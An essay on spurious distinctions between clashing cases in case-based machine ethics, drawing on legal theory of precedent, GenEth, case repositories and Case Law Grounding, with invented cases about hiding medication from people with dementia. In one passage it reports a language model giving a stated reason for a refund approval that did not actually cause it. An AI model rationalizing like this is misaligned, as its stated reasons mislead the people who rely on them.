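# Spurious distinctions between cases in case-based machine ethics

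## What is a spurious distinction between two cases?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build AI systems that behave acceptably, and one branch of it works from examples. A general principle such as "be fair" often leaves unclear what a system should do in a given situation. So builders also collect specific situations, decide what the system should do in each, and let it consult the collection when a new request arrives. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing this for requests for legal advice, with lawyers and members of the public deciding what the system should do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains that part of the appeal is that people can often agree about a particular case even when they could never agree about the principle behind it. Common-law courts have long worked in a similar way, settling disputes partly by looking at how earlier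 courts settled similar ones.

A *case repository* is a collection of cases and their verdicts, used to guide how an AI system treats new cases. A *verdict* is the judgment on a case, such as "help" or "refuse". The *curator* is the person or group that maintains the repository, and a *precedent* is a decided case that should guide or bind later decisions.

A curator will eventually find a *clash*, which is a pair of cases that look alike in what matters but have opposite verdicts. The verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different cases. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019), which draws on the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, explains the sense in which the pair is still inconsistent. If the two cases were the same case, the two responses would lead to actions that can't both be taken.

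Here is an invented pair of cases. In Case A, a son asks an AI assistant how to hide a blood-pressure tablet in yoghurt for his father, who has dementia and spits out his pills. The verdict is "help". In Case B, a paid carer asks how to hide the same tablet in soup for a woman with dementia who, while still competent to decide, stated in writing that nobody was to hide medication in her food. The verdict is "refuse". The situation is common enough. In the interview study *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, every care worker described ways of getting round a refusal, and one mentioned mixing the medicine with food.

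At a glance, A and B are the same request, in which somebody wants to get a tablet into a person with dementia without that person knowing. An experiment on refunds and insurance claims suggests that leaving such a pair alone is a problem. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, showed language models a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases that were near-copies of it. Switching the recorded decisions on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points. In a separate run with one model, the same switch moved approvals by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request itself, but by only 9 when they were near-copies of another request under the same policy. The closest precedents have the most influence, and in a clash the close precedents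 favour opposite answers. If a daughter now asks about a father who hides pills under his tongue, the answer she gets could well depend on whether the system retrieves A or B.

### Three honest responses to a clash

The curator can change a verdict. Paulo retells a wartime example in which a Norwegian family is sheltering Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run. The mother decides that they must surrender him because the Nazis will murder the whole family if they discover him. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She can find no morally relevant difference between Jan and Marius, and she is far more confident in her judgment about Marius, so she gives up her first judgment. Lawyers call it *overruling* when a court openly declares an earlier decision wrong, and the term also fits changing a verdict in a repository.

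The curator can instead name a relevant difference. Paulo illustrates this with Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving in a distant country. Many people think they must ruin a suit to save the first child but may buy luxuries instead of feeding the second. They might justify this by citing distance, or the fact that many others could feed the starving child. Singer replied to the point about others by imagining idle bystanders around the pond, and he thinks the duty to wade in remains. One can dispute that, but the exchange shows that a proposed difference is a moral claim, which the person who makes it has to defend.

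The remaining option is to record the conflict as unresolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a person may believe that an earlier and a later decision are both correct without knowing how to reconcile them. A curator in that position can keep both verdicts and flag the pair, which is less satisfying than resolving the conflict but doesn't mislead anyone.

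A *spurious distinction* is a false version of the second response. The curator cites a difference between the cases that removes the clash from the records but does not justify the different verdicts.

### Why distinguishing is often right

Lawyers call the honest version *distinguishing*, which means declining to follow a precedent by pointing to a difference between it and the present case. Which cases a precedent covers depends on its *ratio*, the ground of the decision, stated as the facts that sufficed for its result. The ratio of Case A might be that the patient has dementia, needs the tablet and will not take it. All of this could also be true of the woman in Case B. If so, A covers B, and anyone who wants to keep "refuse" in B must either distinguish A or overrule it.

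The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the law of trusts. A trustee wrongly gives away property that he holds for somebody else. The recipient acted in good faith but paid nothing, and the court orders her to give the property back. In a later case, every fact that sufficed for that result is present again, but the recipient has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may still let her keep the property, because she has relied on the gift and would now suffer if she had to return it. That decision would not imply that the first court made a mistake.

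Courts and curators can hardly avoid drawing distinctions between cases. No two cases are identical, if only because they happen at different times or places, and the first description of a case usually leaves something out. Feng and colleagues collected a question from a mobile game company that sold user data and wanted a legal strategy. The question did not mention children, but the lawyers the researchers consulted wanted to know whether minors played the game. A curator who learned that they did would have good reason to treat the company differently from one with only adult customers.

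Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that any case is like, and unlike, any other in infinitely many ways. A curator who looks for a difference between two clashing cases will therefore always find one, so finding one is not enough to justify deciding them differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a new fact justifies a different result only if it makes the argument against the earlier result stronger than it was on the earlier facts alone. Suppose the first trust case concerned a painting and the next concerns a field. If land raises no special considerations here, the court must follow the precedent, even though paintings and fields are different.

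A critic can apply that standard only if the reason for a distinction is written down. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) built a system in which a person or a language model marks each retrieved past case as either "precedent" or "doesn't apply", their label for a distinguished case. To save labour, they asked only whether a case applied, not why. In four of the five groups, the system's decisions matched the group's judgments better than decisions from written rules did. This suggests that much of the unexplained distinguishing was sound, but critics have no stated reasons to examine.

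### The four differences between Case A and Case B

The two medication cases differ in the patient's sex, the food, the carer's pay and the written refusal. A *factor* is a recorded feature that counts in favour of one verdict, and the four features are probably not all factors.

The patient's sex is a spurious distinction between two cases that both concern a patient's claim to know what they are swallowing. It is hard to see why a woman's claim would be stronger than a man's.

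The food also seems irrelevant, with one reservation. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care services in England, warns that some medicines stop working when mixed with certain foods, and that crushing a slow-release tablet might cause an overdose. If soup spoiled this tablet and yoghurt did not, the food would matter, but as a reason to recommend yoghurt rather than to refuse to help the carer.

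Payment carries some weight, but it does little to support a flat refusal. The CQC tells care services that nobody may decide alone to hide a medicine. Care staff, the prescriber and a family member or advocate have to agree that it is in the person's best interests, and the service must keep records. A paid carer who asks a chatbot may be skipping all of this. That supports sending the carer back to the team, but a son acting on his own would do well to talk to the prescriber too. The regulator's main conditions for hiding a medicine don't depend on who is asking: the person must actively refuse it, lack the capacity to understand what refusing means, and need it for their health.

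That leaves the written refusal, which seems to matter most. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs such decisions in England and Wales, an adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance (section 24), and a valid and applicable refusal has the same effect as if the person made it now, with capacity (section 26). Lawyers might argue over whether this woman refused a "specified treatment", since she objected to the hiding and perhaps not to the tablet, but the moral point doesn't depend on the legal answer. If anything excuses deceiving a person with dementia about her medicine, it is that she cannot decide the matter for herself, and this woman had already decided it in her written refusal.

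Even so, the difference depends on how complete the records are. The father in Case A may once have signed the same kind of statement, and his son may not have mentioned it or known about it. If he did sign one, the distinction no longer holds. Case A also includes no record of any assessment of the father's capacity, and the CQC forbids care staff to infer incapacity from a diagnosis. Feng and colleagues suspected that cases lacking key details, as Case A does, make weak precedents. The right response to this clash might be to keep the distinction and revisit "help" as well.

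### Two faults that come apart

Even if a cited difference has enough weight to justify opposite verdicts, it may not be what produced them. *Rationalization* is finding a justification after making a judgment and presenting it as the reason for that judgment. The American legal realists, a group of early twentieth-century critics, suspected judges of doing this routinely.

Yao and colleagues give an example from a machine. A customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised online mode. With three past cases marked "deny" beside the request, the model approved it in none of six tries. With the same three cases marked "approve", it approved in all six. In one of these approvals the stated reason was that the missing online mode was valid grounds for a discretionary refund. But the customer had made that complaint under both conditions, so it cannot account for the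 switch. The marks account for it. (The model's reason did include the words "as in similar past cases", which is halfway to a confession.)

A difference can have both faults, only one of them, or neither. For example, a reviewer might give Case B its verdict, and a curator might later have to explain why that verdict differs from Case A's.

If the reviewer stopped at the written refusal and refused on that ground, and the curator cites it, the distinction has neither fault.

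Suppose instead that the reviewer thinks women need more protection than men from this sort of trick, refuses for that reason, and says so. The curator records the patient's sex as the difference between the cases. That difference explains why the verdicts diverge but does nothing to justify them, so the distinction is spurious even though everyone reported it honestly.

Now suppose the reviewer is tired and refuses Case B after a long afternoon of refusals. Months later, the curator notices that the two verdicts conflict and explains this by writing that soup is different from yoghurt. This distinction has both faults, because the type of food doesn't justify different verdicts and played no part in either one.

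The awkward case is a rationalized distinction that happens to be right. Suppose the same tired reviewer never took in the written refusal, and the curator, who needs to reconcile the two cases, rereads them, finds the refusal and cites it. The refusal doesn't explain how the reviewer reached the verdict, but it justifies the verdict as well as it would have if an attentive reviewer had cited it. The distinction is therefore not spurious, and it would be a mistake to reject it because of its origin. Its origin does reduce confidence in the reviewer's other verdicts and the curator's other distinctions. The reviewer would also have refused a carer whose patient had left no instructions, so other verdicts from the same afternoon may be wrong. And a curator who accepts the first difference that removes a clash was right by luck here and may accept a spurious distinction next time.

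Catching both faults requires two tests. The *relevance test* is whether the cited difference matters morally. The *process test* is whether someone drew the distinction only to reconcile the verdicts.

### Pascal's charge against the casuists

Casuistry, the practice of settling moral questions by comparing particular cases, was accused of drawing spurious distinctions in the seventeenth century. In Pascal's *Letter VI*, one of the satirical *Provincial Letters*, dated 10 April 1656, an invented Jesuit explains how his colleagues reconcile their opinions with papal decrees that seem to contradict them. Pope Gregory XIV had denied assassins sanctuary in churches. The casuists reply that "assassin" covers only those who kill for money, so a man who kills treacherously to oblige a friend may still claim sanctuary. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry*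 (1988). According to Spohn's *Notes on Moral Theology* (1993), they hold that the casuist starts from clear paradigm cases and asks whether changed circumstances still preserve the values that the paradigm embodies. A distinction based on whether the killer was paid would surely fail that test. Gaffney (1990), reviewing *The Abuse of Casuistry*, points out that Jonsen and Toulmin contradict themselves, first allowing that Pascal may have attacked "just bad casuistry" and later insisting that he rejected it "root and branch". If their first reading is right, Pascal and his critics disagree much less, since both would hold that some distinctions are spurious and others are not.

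## How does an arbitrary difference get into an AI case repository?

A person or a language model can add a difference to an AI case repository without anyone asking whether it matters. This can happen when they choose which details of a case to record, write the cases, or decide which old cases bear on a new one. The casuists Pascal criticized, by contrast, had to argue for their distinctions in print, where he could find them.

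### GenEth: the program finds the contradiction, the ethicist supplies the feature

An older program called GenEth shows the mechanism in its simplest form, because it turns every case into a short row of numbers (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, marks one as better, and lists the ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature has a corresponding duty to minimize or maximize it. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better one's, and the resulting row of differences is the case.

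Their example is a car that can take control from its driver. The duties, in order, are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent harm to people. In one case the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane on a clear road. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking control, so the case is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), meaning taking control does better by 2 on lane-keeping and worse by 2 on autonomy. The program learned a principle from six such cases. The principle is a list of conditions, and an action is preferable if it meets any one of them. One condition requires only that the action do better on lane-keeping by at least 1.

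Two of the six cases concern speeding. In one, the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, and the car should leave him alone. In the other, the driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. If the ethicist had recorded only autonomy and speed, and had used no number larger than 1, taking control would score (−1, 1) and leaving the driver alone would score (1, −1) in both cases, yet the verdicts would be opposite. Under Anderson and Anderson's rule, an action can't be right in one case and wrong in another if both have the same features to the same degree. So if both verdicts are correct, either one case has a feature that the other lacks, or the scores are too coarse to show a difference of degree. Both explanations apply here, since the hospital case has harm to the passenger as an extra feature and the reckless driver's speeding scores 2 instead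 of 1. Few people would call the distinction between these cases spurious.

The rule is sound, but its conclusion depends on whether its "if" clause is true. *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson's earlier account of the same program, describes how contradictions are handled. When one turns up, the program prompts the user to change a verdict, add a feature, or widen the range of scores for an existing feature, and any one of these is enough to resolve it.

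In their worked example, a machine reminds patients to take their medicine and must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient doesn't take it. One patient would get a small benefit from the medicine and doesn't want it now, and the verdict is not to notify. Another would get a considerable benefit and doesn't want it either, and the verdict is to notify. The two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, so the user widens the scale for benefit. A third patient would get a small benefit and doesn't respond to the reminder. The verdict is to notify, which contradicts the first case, and this time the user adds a new feature called "interaction".

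Silence plausibly matters, since a silent patient may be in trouble. But the user could have separated the two cases without a new feature, by scoring autonomy at 0 for the silent patient. Instead, the user had scored notifying as a violation of that patient's autonomy, exactly as for the patient who said no. That is odd, because a patient who says nothing has made no choice to override. The program cannot rank one repair above the other, or either of them above a worse one.

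The new feature affects more than the two cases it separated. The final principle includes a condition, derived from a single case, that makes notifying preferable whenever it does better on interaction by at least 1, whatever the scores for harm, benefit and autonomy.

GenEth has two checks. First, it prompts the user to confirm each duty it infers from a feature. When it inferred a duty to minimize benefit to the patient, the user rejected it. A curator who entered soup as a feature to separate Case A from Case B would have to confirm a duty to minimize soup, and might be too embarrassed to go through with it. But the curator also needs to remove the contradiction between the cases, and so has a reason to confirm the duty. Second, the preferred action must do better than its rival on at least one duty, but a feature invented to support the verdict automatically meets this requirement.

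To evaluate the principles, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases from which the program had learned. The test compares only verdicts, so it can't detect a bad reason for a good verdict. A principle with a soup clause would get both Case A and Case B right. Anderson and Anderson's best protection against arbitrary differences is their view that machines should make no decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. If ethicists agree on both verdicts, it is at least reasonable to look for a difference between the cases.

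### The case repository process

In GenEth, someone has to translate each case into scores. The University of Washington researchers who proposed case repositories left their cases in ordinary English, which is far more convenient but makes it harder to see which details affected the judgment.

Feng and colleagues started with 33 "seed" legal questions that people might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts considered five kinds of response, from a content warning to a specific answer with facts, and named the dimensions their choice depended on. For the company that sold its players' data, these included where the company operates, what its advertisers collect, and how it words its terms of service. A proposed difference gets some scrutiny at this stage because the other lawyers in the workshop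 comment on it.

In the next stage, the researchers gave GPT-4 a seed question and one dimension, and asked it to write new versions that varied along that dimension. They print three versions that are supposed to differ only in what the advertisers do. In the first the advertisers collect no data, in the second they collect it and keep it to themselves, and in the third they share it with the company. But the second version also has the company "clearly communicate" its data sales in its terms of service, where the original question only noted them there. The terms of service were a separate dimension on the experts' list. If raters judged the second company less harshly, a curator would have no evidence for whether the advertisers' conduct or the clearer disclosure was the reason.

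Members of the public then rate the five responses to each case on three five-point scales: how appropriate the response is, how likely it is to harm the rater, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. The scales don't record raters' reasons. The researchers sensibly assign cases to raters at random, but this means that different people may rate two near-identical cases. Some clashes will therefore come from differences between the raters, not the cases. A curator who assumes that every clash reflects a difference between the cases will search for one and find it, even when the clash came from the raters.

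Crowd workers can also edit a case, by having the model vary it again or by retyping the text. This clears up nonsense and fills in missing details before the case goes out for rating, which is the right order. The same tool would do harm if a curator took two similar cases with conflicting verdicts and added details to one until they no longer looked alike.

### Case Law Grounding

A repository also needs a method for applying old cases to new ones. Chen and Zhang tested theirs on two tasks, deciding whether to keep or remove a Reddit comment and rating how toxic a social media post is. The method has three steps:

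1. The system retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each of them as a precedent or as not applying.
3. The most common verdict among the precedents becomes the decision, and the closest precedent breaks any tie.

Unexplained differences enter at the second step. In the human version, an annotator clicks a button under each past case. Chen and Zhang define a precedent as a past case that supports a similar decision in the new one, meaning one on the same side of the decision boundary. An annotator who already wants to remove a comment can satisfy that definition by marking the removed comments as precedents and passing over the rest.

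In the model version, the prompt contains the new comment, one past comment and the moderator's decision on it, and the model answers "relevant" or "not relevant". The instructions count a past decision as relevant if the two comments have some similarities, which any two comments do. Because the prompt includes the past decision, that decision can influence the model's answer. Each past case goes into a separate prompt that contains no record of the others. The model could therefore reject one precedent because of a detail that is equally present in a precedent it accepts, and nothing in the procedure would detect the inconsistency.

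The third step removes any remaining conflict between the chosen precedents by taking the majority verdict. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that in a court such a conflict would call for further deliberation. If the annotator rejects all 15 cases, the rule treats them as tied at zero votes and adopts the verdict of the closest case, even though the annotator has just marked that case as not applying.

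The method still beat written rules in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points in accuracy for people and 20.8 to 32.9 for the model version. The fifth group, a forum where people judge one another's personal conflicts, showed no significant gain. Annotators also gave a free verdict after looking through the past cases, and in the four groups that benefited, these were not significantly better than verdicts from rules. The gain seems to come from binding the decision to the marked cases, which makes the decision depend entirely on marks that have no reasons attached.

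Some of the human samples were tiny (one forum's result rests on ten comments). A larger worry is that accuracy for Reddit comments means agreement with what the moderators did. If moderators treat like cases differently for no good reason, a system that copies them is scored as perfectly accurate. Yao and colleagues point out that the method treats past cases as correctly labelled.

### Who chooses the dimensions?

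Caputo, who has since begun working with the Washington group, finds a gap in the case-based approach. Experts choose the dimensions along which the cases vary, but the approach doesn't determine which dimensions a model will use when it extends the pattern to a new case. The model's behaviour on new cases is hard to predict, and showing it enough examples to cover every possibility would be impractical.

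He also objects that a list drawn up by experts leaves out the views of everyone who wasn't consulted. He would drop the experts from this stage. A model would generate varied cases, members of the public would decide them and explain their decisions, and a sense of which similarities matter might emerge over time. Asking people for reasons is clearly better than using a five-point scale. But opening up the list of dimensions makes it longer, and a longer list contains more differences that separate two cases by accident.

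Caputo's discussion of discretion begins with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that rules in ordinary language are vague at the edges, where judges have to choose. A critic of reasoning from cases might add that such a judge can pick whichever analogy suits. Caputo reports Sunstein's reply that general principles leave judges even more freedom. Sunstein's example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization. Sunstein thinks Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned from the public welfare to the result he preferred and used analogy to justify it afterwards, and that a proper survey of the precedents would have restrained him. Perhaps it would have, but Holmes was still able to find analogies for the result he preferred.

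Caputo hopes that AI could reduce this kind of freedom. A model trained on the relevant precedents could check whether a judge's decision plausibly extends them, and unlike the judge, it would not be aiming for a political outcome. That may be true of a model that only checks decisions, but a model used to make a repository consistent does have a goal, which is to make the clash disappear.

### Newer systems

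*CyberJurors* (2026) describes a system with roughly that job, for disputes between online buyers and sellers. For each past dispute, a language model writes a general guideline from the decisions and reasons of 17 human jurors. To keep the collection consistent, the system refines each new case's guideline in line with the norms already accepted. Having the jurors' reasons is an advantage over having only their marks, as in Case Law Grounding. But if one panel departs from an earlier panel for no good reason, the easiest way to write a guideline that fits both panels' decisions is to include some detail of the new dispute.

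In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the lessons of cases into the model itself. They give a model brief safety rules with illustrative cases, have it write out its reasoning about unsafe requests, and reward it for the right response and for good reasoning. Training on cases seems to work better than training on long rulebooks. In a preliminary experiment with a small open model, LLaMA-3-8B, the score for harmful answers under one attack designed to defeat safety training was 38.4 before any extra training, 33.9 after training on detailed rules, and 27.5 after training on cases. The drawback here is that the training requests are ones the model should refuse, so the verdict is fixed in advance and the model learns to write reasons that lead to it. The reward for good reasoning may remove the worst of these reasons, but any poor distinctions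 that remain are stored in the model's weights, where a curator can't look them up.

Two systems for groups expose a proposed difference between cases to people who might object to it. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), members of a group propose, criticize and revise policies by discussing concrete cases and voting on them. Students in two university classes used it to decide which uses of generative AI their courses should allow. *Botender* (2025) applies the idea to how a community's bot behaves, and automatically generates cases to help members find out where they disagree. A vote can't establish that a difference matters, but a student who proposed an arbitrary one, such as allowing chatbots only on Tuesdays, would have to justify it to the others.

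A system can also leave a contradiction between cases unresolved. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a legal reasoning program whose builders found contradictory rulings while encoding cases by hand. They ranked the rulings by three traditional maxims: a specific ruling beats a general one, a higher authority beats a lower one, and a later ruling beats an earlier one. The maxims conflicted for two rulings that disagreed about whether neck pain can count as a personal injury, because one was later and the other came from a higher authority. In such cases the program's output states that there is a contradiction, which is more candid than inventing a difference. The first maxim still carries a risk, because adding "in soup" to a ruling makes it more specific and so gives it priority.

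### Why a difference is nearly always available

Finding a difference between two clashing cases means little. Suppose each case records 20 independent yes-or-no details, each equally likely to be yes or no. Two cases differ on any given detail with probability 1/2, so they differ on 10 details on average and match on all 20 with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

Real details often don't split cases evenly. If each of 20 details were a "yes" in only one case in ten, two cases would differ on a given detail with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. They would differ on 3.6 details on average and match on all 20 about 2% of the time. Clashing cases also resemble each other more than random pairs do, which is why they clash. But a curator needs only one difference to separate two cases, and a paragraph of English contains many more than 20 details.

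This mistake is called *overfitting*. A rule fits the cases it was built from because it relies on their accidental features, and then fails on others. One protection is to require the difference to fit more cases. Suppose N cases have settled verdicts, and a detail has no bearing on any of them. The detail lines up perfectly if it is present in every refusal and absent from every other case, or the reverse. Under the original assumptions, the chance of this is 2 × (1/2)^N. The table gives the chance that at least one irrelevant detail lines up, depending on how many details there are to search.

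| Cases that the difference must fit | 20 details | 200 details |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 47% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 4% | 32% |

With only two cases, at least one useless detail will almost certainly fit. This is unlikely with ten cases and a short list of details, but a list of 200 raises the chance back to about one in three. This is a drawback of Caputo's longer list and a reason to worry about language models, which can keep producing candidate differences from free text for as long as they are prompted.

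### What "refuse when the food is soup" does to the next case

The rule "refuse when the food is soup" gives the recorded verdicts in both medication cases, allowing the yoghurt in Case A and refusing the soup in Case B. The rule "refuse when the patient has forbidden it in writing" does too. The verdicts alone aren't enough to choose between the rules, so somebody has to judge which difference matters.

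Suppose a daughter asks how to hide a tablet in soup for her mother, who has dementia, needs the medicine, spits it out and has never left any instructions. She is in the same position as the son in Case A, but under the soup rule she is wrongly refused help, and her mother may go without the tablet. Then suppose a carer asks how to hide medicine in yoghurt for a man who wrote, while still competent, that nobody may hide medicine in his food. Under the soup rule the carer gets help, which is the same wrong that the refusal in Case B prevented.

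The damage grows if the system stores its own decisions. Feng and colleagues want to add queries that have no close precedent to the repository as new cases. If the daughter's request is added with the verdict "refuse", the repository has two soup cases, both refusals, and the soup rule looks better supported even though the second verdict came from the rule itself. The protection in the table works only when people decide the additional cases without using the rule. Under Case Law Grounding's majority vote, the two refusals could also outvote Case A the next time somebody asks about soup. A curator who later gives up the soup rule has to find every verdict that came from it, and can't identify them if the repository stores verdicts without reasons.

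## What did the legal realists say about judges who distinguish precedents, and were they right?

A common-law court could adopt the soup rule without breaking any formal rule about precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court that distinguishes an earlier case has to meet only two formal conditions. Its new ruling must keep every fact in the earlier ratio, and it must still support the result the earlier court reached. In practice, the court adds a fact to the earlier list of facts and attaches the opposite result to the longer list.

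The ratio suggested earlier for Case A has three facts: dementia, a tablet the patient needs, and a patient who will not take it. A court deciding Case B could rule that the assistant should refuse when all three are present and the patient is about to eat soup. That ruling keeps the entire earlier ratio and still gives "help" in Case A, where the food was yoghurt. A ruling based on the written refusal would also meet both conditions, so they can't separate a weighty difference from a silly one.

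They do exclude some arguments. The court can't refuse the carer on the ground that the patient won't know about the tablet. The father in Case A won't know either, so a ruling based on that fact would have gone against his son too.

A court that cannot overrule a decision may still distinguish it. England's Court of Appeal has to follow the country's highest court even when it thinks the higher court made a mistake, but it is free to distinguish the higher court's decisions. A judge who wants to avoid repeating the mistake therefore has to find a difference between the cases, and the legal realists thought judges were very good at finding one.

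### Llewellyn's two doctrines

In *The Bramble Bush*, the law professor Karl Llewellyn (1930) told students that courts use two contradictory doctrines of precedent. On the strict view, a precedent is authority only for what the earlier court had to decide on the facts before it. A later court can re-examine those facts, conclude that much of what the earlier judge said went beyond them, and set that part aside. On the loose view, a precedent is authority for any point on which the earlier court chose to rest its decision, no matter how broadly the judge stated it or how little the facts required it.

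Lawyers and judges apply the strict view to precedents they dislike and the loose view to precedents they can use. Llewellyn compared the strict view to a surgeon's knife and the loose view to a springboard. A judge may use both in the same opinion, cutting down half the older cases and building on the other half. Llewellyn thought the profession considered both views respectable.

At the extreme of the strict view, a court "confines" a precedent to its particular facts. Llewellyn parodied such a ruling as "This rule holds only of redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars." A red-haired man called Walpole might have won a case about his pale magenta Buick, for example, and a later court that disliked the decision might restrict it to people and cars of that description. The precedent would still stand but would be unlikely ever to apply again. Llewellyn remarked that the later court has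 in effect overruled it, and that only a "somewhat absurd" convention against admitting a court's past errors keeps the judges from doing so openly. The soup rule doesn't go that far, since many people eat soup. But a curator could keep adding details to Case A until "help" applied only to that son, that father and that brand of yoghurt.

Llewellyn concluded that in doubtful cases, earlier decisions usually "speak ambiguously until the court has made up its mind" about which of them it wants. He advised students to read every case twice, once for the most that a friendly court could make it stand for and once for the least that a hostile court would have to accept. To predict a decision, they would also need to know how the judges were likely to react to the facts.

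Llewellyn mostly approved of this practice, though his account can sound like an exposé of dishonest judges. He thought having both doctrines let courts discard old mistakes while keeping old insights. He also thought a record of past decisions helps the public catch a biased or corrupt official, because people can compare the official's decisions with earlier ones. He noticed that the strict technique is difficult, so only a skilful judge can get free of a bad precedent. A curator with a language model no longer needs that skill, because the model can produce a distinction on request.

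### The argument from indeterminacy

Other realists gave a logical argument for the same freedom. Bloustein (1964), in *Logic and Legal Realism*, recounts an example that Herman Oliphant published in 1928. A court holds that a father is not liable for inducing his daughter to break her promise to marry. The decision might stand for any of these rules:

- Fathers are not liable for inducing daughters to break promises of marriage.
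- Parents are not liable for inducing daughters to break promises of marriage.
- Nobody is liable for inducing a breach of a marriage contract.
- Parents are not liable for inducing a breach of any kind of contract.

All four rules fit the result. If somebody sues a mother who did the same thing, every rule except the one about fathers protects her. If the defendant is a meddling friend, only the rule about "nobody" protects the defendant. If a father has talked his son out of a contract of employment, only the rule about "any kind of contract" does. The original decision doesn't settle which of these people should win.

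Bloustein also quotes the legal theorist Julius Stone, who said that a case with ten facts can support as many rules as there are combinations of those facts. That makes 1,023 rules if each uses at least one fact, even without varying the level of generality. Felix Cohen argued in 1931 that any finite set of decisions fits infinitely many rules, and that these rules give conflicting results in the next case. He added that, by logic alone, a change in the parties' names is as large as the difference between care and negligence. Jerome Frank drew the broadest conclusion, that a judge makes law whenever he decides a case.

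Put as a series of steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A lawyer can describe the facts of a decided case in many ways, and each description yields a different rule.
2. All of these rules fit the result of the case.
3. In the next case, some of the rules require the same result and others leave the court free to reach the opposite one.
4. So the earlier result does not logically compel a result in the next case.
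5. Where logic does not compel a result, the judge's own view of policy or ethics decides it.
6. So precedents do not bind judges, and a distinction only expresses what the judge prefers.

Everything up to step 4 is sound, as the soup rule and the written-refusal rule showed. The weak point is step 5.

Bloustein replies that the realists confused a reason with a logically necessary reason. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court upheld an award against a car manufacturer to a man injured when a defective wheel broke on his car, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Bloustein imagines that a week later a man called MacDougal is injured in the same way. A court could hold, without contradicting itself, that the first decision protects only people called MacPherson. No lawyer would take this distinction seriously, just as nobody plans for the sun not to rise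 tomorrow, although that is also logically possible.

Step 5 also leaves out the reasons the first court gave. The encyclopedia describes a woman who became ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable, and its decision might cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if the maker is careless. A court's reasoning will usually support one of these readings over the others. A case repository that stores only "help" or "refuse" contains no reasoning, so the realists' argument is more damaging to it than to a court.

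Bloustein chose an easy example, however. A court can't limit the Buick decision to people called MacPherson because another settled rule makes a plaintiff's name irrelevant in negligence. His real example, from twenty years after the Buick case, is harder. An organization bought a coffee urn with a defective handle, and the urn scalded a caterer it employed. The court treated the Buick case as a controlling precedent, and Bloustein thinks most lawyers would agree at once. But a court that wanted the opposite result could have argued that an urn is less dangerous than a car, or that a manufacturer owes less to someone who didn't buy the product. Neither argument is as silly as the one about surnames. Bloustein admits that he has no precise test for which readings of a case are legally possible. But he does show that some distinctions are much worse than others, which is enough to defeat step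 6.

### What might limit the choice

Legal philosophers have tried to state what makes a distinction acceptable. The encyclopedia reports Joseph Raz's suggestion that a court may modify an earlier ruling only in a way the earlier court would have chosen if it had faced the new facts. Frederick Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. The encyclopedia objects that courts often distinguish without asking what the earlier court would have done, and don't usually start from a presumption against distinguishing. This is a good objection to the two limits as descriptions of the common law, but a curator can adopt stricter rules than courts follow. Raz's limit is attractive when the people who gave the first verdict are still available, because someone could ask them whether the new fact would have changed it.

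Grant Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, treats a precedent as a decision about which side had the better reasons in one particular case, which later courts must treat as correct. A later judge who thinks the reasons never favoured the winner might want to confine the case to the narrowest facts possible, for example by applying it only to redheaded Walpoles. Lamond's condition prevents this by requiring the new fact to strengthen the case against the earlier result. The same condition ruled out distinguishing a field from a painting.

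A curator might think that nobody should ever hide medicine from anyone, and so disagree with "help" in Case A. She still has to accept that verdict as correct, so she can't justify "refuse" in Case B by saying that the carer would be deceiving the patient, since the son in Case A would be deceiving his father too. She can cite the written refusal, because it is an objection that didn't exist in Case A, but not the soup, which adds nothing to the case against hiding tablets. John Horty has since turned a related idea into a formal model.

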